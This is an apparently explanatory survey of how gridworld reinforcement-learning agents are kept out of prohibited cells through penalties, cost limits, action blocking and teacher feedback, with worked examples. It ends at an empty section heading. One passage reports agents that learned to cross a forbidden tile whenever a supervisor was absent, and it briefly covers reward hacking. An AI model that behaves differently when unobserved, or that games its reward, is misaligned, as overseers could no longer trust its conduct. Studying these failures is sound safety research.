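# Teaching gridworld agents to avoid prohibited states: penalties, hard constraints and teacher feedback

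## Gridworlds, prohibited states and ways to state a prohibition

A gridworld is a small artificial environment of square cells in which a learning agent moves one cell at a time towards a goal. Gridworlds are a common test bed in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. In the grids discussed here, the agent's designer or teacher wants it to stay out of one or more cells, called prohibited states. The agent can enter a prohibited state, and the shortest path to the goal may pass through one, but each entry counts as a violation.

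Research on this subject has to settle how to enforce a prohibition and how to communicate it to the agent. A designer can enforce it by subtracting a penalty from the agent's score, limiting how often the agent may violate it, or blocking prohibited moves. Communicating it raises the question of how the agent should interpret a teacher's praise, criticism or instructions.

### Why researchers use grids, and what grids leave out

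In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at the AI company DeepMind built nine grids, none larger than ten cells by ten. They kept the grids small so that the agent would have little to learn and few other factors could confound an experiment. They also suggested using the grids as a minimum check, because an algorithm that misbehaves on a grid this small will probably misbehave in the real world too, where testing is much harder. However, they warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

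A newer reason to use gridworlds comes from work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. Most known cases were discovered after the fact, in large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. Grids can produce the same kind of failure on demand, so *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) rewrote the DeepMind grids as text for language models to play. The results also weaken the claim that grids keep other factors out. In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved up into lava because it misjudged its position relative to the safe gap, not because it misunderstood what lava was. Judged by the score alone, this error would have looked like recklessness.

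Gridworlds leave out most of what makes a real prohibition hard to apply. The agent's input includes the type of every cell, so it never has to work out whether a rule applies where it is. There is usually only one rule, with no others to conflict with it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on five of the DeepMind grids. To narrow this gap, it pairs each grid with an office task that poses the same safety problem, such as a database migration or a compliance review.

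### The example grid and its vocabulary

One small grid is enough to fix the terms.

```
row 3    .   .   .   .   .
row 2    .   .   #   .   .
row 1    A   .   X   .   G
```

The agent starts at A and has to reach the goal G. X is the prohibited cell and # is a wall, which the agent cannot enter. Coordinates give the column and then the row, so A is (1,1), X is (3,1) and G is (5,1). Each move gives a reward of −1, and the episode (one run of the task) ends at G. The direct route takes 4 moves to the right and includes one violation. Because of the wall, an agent that avoids X has to go up to the top row and back down, which takes 8 moves.

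The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Lecture 12* of an introductory MIT course (Shen, 2025) defines an MDP by its states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor, and the agent has to find the policy. These terms apply to the example grid as follows.

- The state s is the agent's situation at one moment, here simply the cell it occupies. There are 14 of them.
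- The action a is one of up, down, left and right.
- The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here it is always 1 or 0; a move into the wall or off the board leaves the agent where it was.
- The reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for an action, here −1 for every move.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
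- The policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing: the probability that it takes action a in state s.
- The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent tries to make its expected value as large as possible.
- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on.

With γ = 1, the direct route returns −4 and the detour −8. With γ = 0.9, they return about −3.4 and −5.7. Discounting narrows the gap because the detour's extra moves come late. From here on, γ is 1 on this grid unless stated otherwise. Leike and colleagues also gave their agents 50 points for reaching the goal. Without discounting, that would raise both returns equally.

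An action's Q-value depends on what the agent does after the action. Suppose the agent is at (2,1), just left of X, and does not know about the prohibition. Moving right has a Q-value of −3 if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Moving up has a Q-value of −5, because the best continuation is to step back down and go through X. If the agent is already committed to the detour, moving up has a Q-value of −7.

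### What makes a prohibited cell norm-like

The forbidden cell X could stand for a pit, a wet floor or a private room. It is norm-like when it works like a social rule. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Real norms are much more complex than a forbidden cell, because they vary with context and range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", but a gridworld can represent some of their structure.

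A norm-like prohibition limits how an agent may pursue its goal, but is not itself the goal. The agent's task is to reach G, so if it stayed at A forever, it would respect the prohibition but fail at the task. Malle and colleagues distinguish prescriptions, which give an agent goals, from prohibitions, which stop it from pursuing a goal by certain actions.

The prohibition also holds when breaking it saves moves, as it does here, by 4. Political philosophers call this a side constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains Nozick's view that certain things may not be done to a person even to achieve a very valuable social outcome. Course notes from Pomona College contrast a side constraint with a goal, explaining that we do not decide whether to respect someone's rights by calculating the effects of doing so.

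Finally, someone other than the agent sets the prohibition. Malle and colleagues observe that many people take milk in their coffee but don't demand it of each other, so it is a preference, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. On a grid, this distinguishes X from a hazard. A robot that breaks in water can no longer reach the goal, so it has its own reason to avoid water. Entering X does not harm the agent unless a designer or teacher attaches a consequence to it. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "norm-like" in this sense for the prohibited rooms in a navigation task at Brown University.

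One of the DeepMind grids tests whether an agent obeys a prohibition when it is not enforced. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent can reach the goal by a short route across a prohibited tile, but it loses 30 points for doing so if the supervisor is present. There is no penalty when the supervisor is away. Leike and colleagues judge the agent by a hidden score that deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. Both learning algorithms they tried learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was away.

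The language models tested by Çağatan and Zhao crossed the prohibited tile whether or not a supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible score and 13.39 on the hidden one. The gap of almost 15 is about what a 30-point deduction would produce if the model crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. This may not have been disobedience, because the models had no good way of knowing the rule. The prompts included the board, the agent's identity and the available moves, but nothing about rewards or prohibitions.

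### Three formulations

N is the number of violations in an episode, and E is the expected value under the agent's policy. A designer can put the prohibition on X into the agent's problem in three ways.

A penalty subtracts a fixed amount p from the reward for each violation:

```
maximise  E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …  −  p·N ]
```

The direct route then scores −4 − p, and the detour still scores −8. The agent has a single number to maximise, and the prohibition is one term in it.

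A cost limit leaves the reward alone and restricts the policies among which the agent may choose:

```
maximise  E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]   subject to   E[N] ≤ d
```

Here d is the average number of violations per episode that the designer will tolerate. The direct route has E[N] = 1 and the detour has E[N] = 0. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained MDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven kinds of constraint for constrained MDPs. The one for unsafe states counts the time steps spent in those states and applies a separate discount factor. Without discounting, this is the same as counting violations if the agent walks straight through X.

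They also show that the probability of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violations, so with d = 0.05, on average at most one episode in twenty can contain a violation. If d is 0, violations must have probability zero, because a count that cannot be negative can only average zero if positive counts have probability zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this step in *SB-TRPO* to turn "the agent never visits an unsafe state" into a limit that ordinary constrained methods can handle.

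A block takes the prohibited moves away:

```
maximise  E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ]
with  π(a | s) = 0  whenever action a in state s can lead into X
```

On the example grid, the agent can enter X only by moving right from (2,1) or left from (4,1). The wall blocks entry from above. Once the designer deletes those two moves, every route to G runs through the top row. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers restrictions of this kind under the names "shields" and "action masks".

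Deleting two moves is enough here because every permitted cell keeps a permitted way out, which is not true of every grid. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes a state that satisfies the constraints now from a state in which the agent's policy will keep satisfying them. If every move from a patch of ice beside X ended in a slide into X, the agent could stand on the ice without violating the prohibition but could not leave without violating it. The designer would therefore have to delete the moves onto the ice as well.

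### Violations during learning and violations by the finished policy

All three formulas describe the policy that the agent should end up with. They are silent on what it does along the way, and an agent that learns by trial and error may enter X many times before it has a good policy. If learning takes K episodes, there are two different quantities to report:

```
violations during learning   =  N₁ + N₂ + … + N_K
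violations when finished     =  E[N] under the policy after episode K
```

An agent that walks through X in each of its first 200 episodes and then always takes the detour has 200 violations on the upper line and none on the lower.

An agent that already knows a safe route can still enter X while exploring. There is more than one 8-move detour. The agent can go right to (2,1), climb to the top row, cross it and come down to (4,1), passing next to X on both sides. Or it can keep to the outer edge of the board, going up the left side and down the right. A finished policy that never strays avoids X on either route. But many learning agents explore by occasionally moving at random. If an agent does so 10 per cent of the time, choosing evenly among the four directions, it has a 0.025 probability of stepping into X from (2,1) and the same probability from (4,1), so it violates the prohibition in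 roughly one episode in twenty on the inner detour. On the outer detour, it takes at least two random moves to end up in X. Leike and colleagues point out more generally that exploration by random action cannot guarantee safety.

Whether violations during training matter depends on where the agent learns. Wagner and colleagues say they care about the finished policy, and assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where violations do no damage. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) starts from the case of a car or robot that learns in the real world, where collisions during training do damage. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by when they aim to be safe. Those that limit the accumulated cost usually aim for safety after learning has converged, while those that guarantee safety throughout training typically impose a constraint on every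 step.

### How a teacher can convey the prohibition

So far, the designer has known that X is prohibited and written that into the problem. Often the agent has to learn the prohibition from a person instead. On the example grid, a teacher could do any of the following.

- Evaluation: the agent enters X, and the teacher responds with "bad", or with a number such as −1.
- Instruction: the agent stands at (2,1), and the teacher names the move it should make, "up".
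- Intervention: the agent tries to go right from (2,1), and the teacher holds it back or substitutes another move.
- Demonstration: the agent watches someone else walk the 8-move detour.
- Rule: the teacher states the prohibition itself, "never enter a cell of type X".

These methods give the agent different information. A rule covers cells that the agent has never been near, as long as it can recognise them. An instruction covers one state, and the agent cannot tell from "up" what is wrong with "right". Prohibitions are hard to teach by demonstration because, as Malle and colleagues note, people who comply with one usually leave no behaviour to observe. On this grid, however, the watching agent can see that the demonstrator took 8 moves when 4 would have been enough, and Malle and colleagues count a visible disadvantage to the person acting as evidence of a norm.

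Evaluation comes after the move, so a learner with no other information has to enter X, or see another agent enter it, before it can discover that X is off limits. Malle and colleagues call this a costly form of learning. A teacher who steps in at (2,1) can prevent even the first violation, but only if they are there at the right moment and see where the agent is about to go.

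## The lava gridworld: how large a penalty must be

On the example grid, the direct route through X scores −4 − p, where p is the penalty, and the detour scores −8, so the agent takes the detour if p is more than 4. With a penalty of 3, the direct route scores −7 and is still better, but with a penalty of 5 it scores −9 and the agent takes the detour.

If the board gains two rows at the top and the wall extends upwards by two cells, the detour takes 12 moves: four up, four across and four down. The agent with a penalty of 5 then goes back to walking through X, because −9 is better than −12, even though the rule and the penalty are unchanged. With a fixed penalty, the agent enters X whenever the extra moves in the detour would reduce its total reward by more than the penalty does.

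The layout is only one of the things that affect the threshold. These are the values that p has to exceed on the original board and on some variants of it:

| Variant | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original grid | 4 |
| 12-move detour | 8 |
| Each move costs 2 | 8 |
| Entering X ends the episode | 6 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Discount factor of 0.9, and 50 points at the goal | 16.4 |
| No cost per move, and 50 points at the goal | 0 |

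Without discounting, the goal reward does not affect the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 50 points are worth about 36 after 4 moves and 24 after 8, so the detour loses about 12 points of the reward's value. In the last variant, the agent gains nothing by arriving sooner, so any penalty is enough.

If the wall reached the top of the board, the only way to G would be through X. Without discounting, no finite penalty p would then keep the agent out of X, because an agent that never reached G would lose a point per move forever, which is worse than any finite penalty.

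### The Minmax penalty

A designer who knows the layout and the rewards can calculate the threshold as above. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that works whatever the task rewards are and that an agent can estimate. They wanted to express both the task and the prohibition in the reward, so that a designer needs no separate cost function and can use any standard learning algorithm.

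In their setting, an unsafe state is terminal: entering it ends the episode, as falling into lava would. They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. On a slippery grid, that probability may still be above zero. The agent receives a special reward on entering an unsafe state, in place of the ordinary reward for the move. Their proposed value for it, the Minmax penalty, is

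```
R̄  =  min{ R_MIN,  (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D / C }
```

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. C is the controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, over all states, in the chance of a safe ending, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. Read literally, this would make C 0 on any grid with two equally safe policies, so the definition has to mean only pairs that differ in safety. In a deterministic grid C is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance.

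Compared with a safe policy, a dangerous one can gain at most R_MAX − R_MIN on each of about D steps, but it raises the probability of ending in the lava by at least C. The formula therefore requires the penalty multiplied by C to exceed (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a four-state "chain-walk" that has a start, a lava state, an intermediate state and a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action leads to the intermediate state and the other leads into the lava, but the two outcomes swap with slip probability q. From the intermediate state, every action reaches the goal with probability 1 − q and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.

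If q is 0, the goal is two moves away and the lava is one. If moving into the lava gives only the usual reward of −1, the agent will do it because that ends the episode sooner. It stops once the reward for entering the lava is below −2. The formula also gives −2, since D is 2, C is 1 and the rewards run from −1 to 0. If q is 0.25, the safer action leads to the lava a quarter of the time and the riskier one three quarters of the time. The agent's choice now changes the probability of entering the lava by only 0.5, so C is 0.5 and the formula gives −4.

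The formula also works on the example grid if X is lava. The longest walk that never repeats a cell passes through all 12 open cells before it ends, so D is 12 and R̄ is −12. This is a larger penalty than necessary, since direct calculation shows that any reward below −7 is enough. The formula uses an R_MAX of 0 here, although every move on the grid gives −1, because the argument about gains per step holds only if the reward range includes 0. With R_MAX at −1, the formula would return −1, which is much too weak.

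### Is the bound exact?

According to the first half of the 2023 theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below R̄, whatever the task rewards are. This is correct, with the two qualifications above. According to the second half, every optimal policy is unsafe if that reward is above R̄, again whatever the task rewards are, which would make R̄ the exact dividing line.

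An example with a single choice refutes the second half. Suppose the agent has one move, either to the goal, for a reward of 1, or into lava. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and D and C are both 1, so R̄ is −1. If the reward for lava is −0.5, the penalty is smaller than the theorem requires, but the agent still goes to the goal because 1 is more than −0.5, and it would do so even with no penalty.

The chain-walk is another counterexample. With a slip probability of 0.25 and a lava reward of −3, the safer action has an expected return of −2.5 and the riskier one about −2.83. The agent chooses the safer action even though −3 is above the formula's threshold of −4. The true threshold for these rewards is about −2.33.

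The Minmax penalty is therefore sufficient, but it is necessary only in the worst cases, such as the chain-walk without slipping. Sufficiency matters more to someone designing an agent, since too large a penalty is usually a smaller problem than too small a one. But outside the worst cases a smaller penalty would also work, so the formula can't be relied on to find the smallest one.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) stated the result differently in a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*. They defined the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, with diameter and controllability providing only a lower and an upper bound on it. They also reported that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

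### Learning the penalty in the lava gridworld

An agent that is still learning its environment knows neither D nor C. The practical algorithm avoids both. R_MIN · D and R_MAX · D are roughly the worst and best returns that any policy could have, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues replace them with the lowest and highest state values that the agent has estimated so far. They leave C out, in effect setting it to 1. The agent repeats these steps:

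1. Take an action and observe the next state and the reward.
2. Update the running minimum and maximum of the rewards and of the estimated values, all of which start at 0.
3. Set the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest value, or to the lowest reward if that is lower.
4. If the next state is unsafe, replace the observed reward with the penalty.
5. Learn from the result in the usual way.

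On the example grid with X as lava, the penalty starts out far too small. The first time the agent falls in, it loses 1, the same as for any other move. If it then learns to walk from A into the lava, the estimated value of A settles at 1 below the current penalty, because A is one move further from the lava than (2,1). That becomes the new lowest value, so the penalty grows by 1. This repeats until the agent loses more than 7 by entering the lava, which makes the detour the better choice. The agent falls into the lava repeatedly before the penalty is large enough.

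Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a goal, a lava cell and a wall the agent must walk around. This grid differs from the "lava world" in the DeepMind set. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaces the one it chose. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the Q-value of each action from experience, and the agent also explored at random 10 per cent of the time. They ran 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs.

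The comparison agents had fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Agents with small penalties learned policies that often fell into the lava, which also made their episodes short. Agents with large penalties were safer but took longer to settle on a policy. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It was larger on grids where the agent slipped more often. More slipping also led to more failures, which no penalty could have prevented entirely because the agent starts right next to the lava.

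All the learned penalties stayed below about 3, which is probably much less than the formula would give. The rewards on this grid span 1.1, so the formula would give a penalty below 3 only if D/C were below 3, and a badly chosen route around a wall can easily take more than three steps. The difference arises because the algorithm uses the values of the policy the agent is learning, while the formula allows for the worst policy the agent could have. The theorem therefore does not show that the algorithm is safe, and the evidence for the algorithm comes from the experiments.

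The larger experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In one of them, a simple robot has to reach a goal on a plane while avoiding hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. They then added the learned penalty to TRPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and compared it with three alternatives:

- plain TRPO, which has only the −1 to discourage collisions;
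- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on violations that the algorithm adjusts during training;
- constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep each policy update within a cost limit.

The two constrained methods had a cost limit of 0. Over 10 runs, all three alternatives learned short, risky paths and kept colliding fairly often. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often and still learned to reach the goal. Its returns were lower, partly because the task also rewards movement towards the goal and a cautious path earns less of this reward.

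The comparison favours the penalty method in one respect, because the method was designed for episodes that end at a collision. In the original task, the robot can drive into a hazard and out again, and it incurs a penalty for every step it spends there. The penalty agent still had fewer violations than the others in that task, but it struggled to do the task itself. This matters for norm-like constraints because a robot that breaks a social rule, such as by crossing a private room, can usually carry on afterwards.

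The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad. A designer could set smaller penalties for lesser harms, but if a penalty is below the threshold, the agent will enter the unsafe state when the shortcut saves enough steps to outweigh it.

*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) is the current version of the work. It uses the same method of learning the penalty. The method works with any base learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards the agent perceives, and it adds no settings that need tuning. In the experiments, agents again learned safe policies in simulated control tasks with many dimensions.

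### The penalty under discounting

Discounting weakens the penalty's effect when the damage comes some time after the mistake. Suppose one wrong step takes the agent from the safe floor onto a frozen slope, where it slides for nine more moves before landing in X. The penalty is ten moves away when the agent chooses that step, and an agent with a low discount factor barely takes it into account.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large the penalty must be in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there, receiving −C at every step forever. Here C stands for the penalty, not controllability. They also assume that once a violation is inevitable, it happens within a known number of steps. H is the largest number of moves from the wrong step to the violation, counting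 both. On the slope, H is 10.

The derivation compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then receives −C forever:

```
unsafe, at best   =  [ r_max · (1 − γ^H)  −  C · γ^H ] / (1 − γ)
```

After a safe action, it can stay out of trouble forever, and at worst it receives r_min at every step:

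```
safe, at worst    =  r_min / (1 − γ)
```

The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

```
C  >  (r_max − r_min) / γ^H  −  r_max
```

Thomas and colleagues count H from the state that the wrong step leads to. This omits the wrong step itself, so their bound is one step too small in the slowest cases. Counting H from the wrong step, as this section does, corrects the bound.

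If rewards on the slope range from −1 to 0, the bound is 1/γ^10. Because the agent receives the penalty C at every step after the violation, a single penalty on entry would have to be C/(1 − γ) to have the same effect.

| Discount factor γ | C must exceed | Equivalent single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 0.9 | 2.87 | 28.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.11 | 110.6 |

The myopic agent needs an enormous penalty because discounting at 0.5 over ten steps shrinks it by a factor of about a thousand. The far-sighted agent also needs a larger one-time penalty than the agent with the intermediate discount factor. Discounting shrinks the penalty much less for this agent, but the penalty must outweigh the long series of one-point losses it expects from staying on the safe floor.

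The bound is cautious, since it assumes the highest possible rewards after a mistake and the lowest after a safe choice, but it is practical because it needs only a few numbers. Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and recalculates C after every episode from the rewards observed so far. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks, where falling over or hitting the ground with the head counted as a violation. Its returns were comparable to those of other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. They remark that safety is "essentially trivial" in a deterministic environment small enough to list in a table, such as a simple gridworld. It becomes difficult when the agent has to predict the consequences of actions it has never tried.

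### When a penalty reproduces a hard constraint

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, a penalty large enough to keep the agent out of X does not distort the rest of its behaviour. In deterministic systems where failure, once inevitable, happens within a bounded time, there is a finite threshold above which every optimal policy for the penalised problem is also optimal for the problem with a hard constraint. Raising the penalty further does not change the optimal policies.

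When p is above 4, the best policy on the example grid never enters X, so it never incurs the penalty. Its return is −8 whether p is 5 or 5 million. The agent behaves as if someone had removed the moves into X, which is what a shield does directly.

The threshold depends on how the designer rewards the task. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated satellite that has to stay in orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty is large enough. When they also rewarded the satellite for being near the target position, regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be about 111. When they instead penalised high speed and use of the thruster, it had to be about 136. Designers often add such extra rewards to make learning easier, but doing so may make an existing penalty too small.

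A very large penalty would cover all of these cases in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. They also leave open whether their result holds when a neural network represents the values. The network uses the same parameters for safe and unsafe states, so an extreme penalty for unsafe states may distort its estimates for safe ones.

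The equivalence also fails if the designer tolerates some violations. Suppose the limit on the example grid is one violation in every ten episodes. The best policy takes the direct route 10 per cent of the time and the detour otherwise, for an average return of −7.6. No fixed penalty per violation makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 4, the agent always goes through X, and above 4, it never does. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, including always going through X.

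The way around this is to penalise only the excess over the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a penalty of this kind, with a finite weight, has the same optimal solutions as the constrained problem. On the grid, the objective would be

```
maximise  E[ r₀ + r₁ + … ]  −  κ · max( 0, E[N] − 0.1 )
```

Taking the direct route more often gains the agent 4 points per extra violation. There is no penalty up to the limit, but the agent loses κ points for each violation beyond it. With κ at 5, the agent therefore does best with a violation rate exactly at the limit of one in ten. Unlike an ordinary reward collected on entering X, this penalty depends on the policy's average violation rate, so the algorithm has to estimate that rate as well.

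An infinite penalty produces a stricter kind of constraint. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that, in its formulation, a penalty weight of 0 gives the unconstrained problem and an infinite weight gives a worst-case constraint, which every possible episode must satisfy. *The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason within a cost limit, uses a penalty that grows without bound. It argues that the resulting policy satisfies the limit with probability 1, provided that some policy can satisfy it and has a finite expected return. If none can, every policy has a value of minus infinity, so the objective cannot rank them. The closed-off board has the same problem if the agent must reach G, because every route there runs through X and an infinite penalty makes them all equally bad.

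All these results assume that the trained agent always takes the best action. Many current algorithms train an agent to keep some randomness, because this helps it explore. They use entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, weighted by a temperature α. The best policy under this objective gives every action some probability, including the move into X.

In this case, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly. But Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) proved in *Viability of Future Actions* that, for any tolerance the designer chooses, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action within that tolerance and brings the probabilities of the safe actions as close as desired to those in the constrained problem. They also proved that above some finite threshold, the policy's most likely action in each state is safe. A designer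 can therefore train the agent with randomness and then deploy a version that always takes the most likely action.

If moving right into X has a value 5 below that of moving up, counting the expected bonuses, the agent chooses right e^(−5/α) times as often as up, where α is the temperature. That is about once for every 150 moves up at a temperature of 1, and more than once for every three at a temperature of 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. In their experiments on a gridworld with a cliff, a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty.

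The same randomness can also make the agent safer. A cell next to the cliff has fewer safe moves, so an agent that values having many options tends to keep its distance. As Massiani and colleagues raised the temperature with the cliff fenced off, the most likely route moved further from the edge and took longer to reach the target. In two simulated control tasks, agents trained at higher temperatures also coped better with random disturbances to their actions. But training a one-legged hopping robot at high temperatures sometimes produced an agent that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

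## The cleaning gridworld: limits on accumulated cost

When the designer sets the penalty for each violation, the number of violations depends on the layout and the rewards. A cost limit instead lets the designer set how many violations are acceptable, and the learning algorithm works out the penalty. The standard model for this is the constrained MDP, and the standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It covers problems in which one controller must meet several objectives, such as carrying as much network traffic as possible while keeping delays short.

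After each move, the agent receives a reward r and a separate cost c, and the limit d applies to the expected total cost. On the example grid, c is 1 for a move into X and 0 for any other move, so the total cost is the number of violations.

If the board grows and the detour takes 12 moves, a designer who uses a penalty has to raise it from above 4 to above 8, but a limit of 0.1 violations per episode means the same on both boards. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. One of their examples required removing at least half of a neural network's connections. Getting within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs with different penalty weights, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, while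 raising a limit visibly changes the requirement. They accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to combine the two signals using an adjustable weight λ (lambda), known as a Lagrange multiplier:

```
max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0:   E[total reward]  −  λ · ( E[total cost] − d )
```

For any given λ, the agent faces an ordinary task with the reward r − λc, so any standard learning algorithm will do. The method repeats these steps:

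1. Start with λ at 0.
2. Train the agent on the reward r − λc.
3. Measure the average cost per episode under the current policy.
4. Add α · (measured cost − d) to λ, where α is a step size. If the result is negative, set λ to 0.
5. Return to step 2.

λ therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack. If α is 0, λ never changes and the method reduces to a fixed penalty.

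Suppose the limit on the example grid is 0.1 violations per episode and α is 1. Suppose also that the agent finds the best route for the current λ in every round, and goes through X if the two routes tie.

| Round | λ | Route | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7, 3.6 | direct | +0.9 each |
| 6 to 10 | 4.5, 4.4, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 | detour | −0.1 each |
| 11 | 4.0 | direct | +0.9 |
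| 12 to 20 | 4.9 down to 4.1 | detour | −0.1 each |
| 21 | 4.0 | direct | +0.9 |

From round 11 on, the agent takes the direct route in one round out of ten. Over many rounds it averages 0.1 violations per episode, which is the limit, but no single round's policy meets the limit exactly.

### Why the best policy is a mixture

As noted earlier, the best policy under this limit takes the direct route as often as the limit allows, in one episode out of ten, and no fixed penalty singles it out. The reason is visible in the combined objective, where q is the proportion of episodes in which the agent takes the direct route:

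```
(−8 + 4q)  −  λ(q − 0.1)   =   −8 + 0.1λ + (4 − λ)q
```

At the right λ, which is 4, q drops out of the formula, so every value of q gives the same score, −7.6. That score is correct, but the agent can't use it to work out which policy to follow.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent can exploit any strategy except random play. In the constrained problem, λ takes the place of the opponent. If the agent always takes the direct route, λ rises and that route stops being the best choice.

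*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a monitoring task. The agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. No fixed weights single out a policy that does this. The paper proves that continually adjusting the weights satisfies the requirements in the long run, with a nearly optimal return, but the designer can't stop at an arbitrary round and keep the current policy. On the example grid, the agent always goes through X if training stops at round 11 and never does if it stops at round 12.

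One solution is to choose the route at random. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, note that with one limit, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. The agent picks one of them at random at the start and follows it throughout. It can instead randomise along the way. Szepesvári reports Altman's result that a problem with n limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. On the example grid, the agent needs to randomise only at A, where it goes right with probability 0.1 and up otherwise.

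Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes λ as an input, and keep updating λ after training so that it tracks how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements.

Randomising can be hard to justify to the people affected. Szepesvári gives the example of self-driving cars, where someone has to be able to explain each decision. If the designer insists on a fixed route, the best permitted route on the example grid is the detour, and the allowance of 0.1 violations doesn't help.

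With a limit of zero, the agent does not need to randomise. The cost can never be below the limit, so λ can only rise or stay the same. Once λ is above 4, the agent takes the detour every time, as it would with a fixed penalty above 4.

### Oscillation during training

The worked example assumes that the agent adapts to each new λ immediately. In practice, a policy takes time to change, and λ keeps moving in the meantime. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, λ passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds of training, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. During that delay, the agent kept violating the requirement and λ rose higher than necessary.

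Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated error, like a thermostat that acts on how cold the room has been all day. They added terms for the current error and for how fast it is changing, which reduced the swings. But *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes oscillation as a widely recognised difficulty, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller to reduce it.

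Szepesvári blames the relative speed of the two updates. Most algorithms change the policy quickly and λ slowly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. When he reversed the speeds, the policy settled on the right mixture, though slowly.

### The cleaning gridworld

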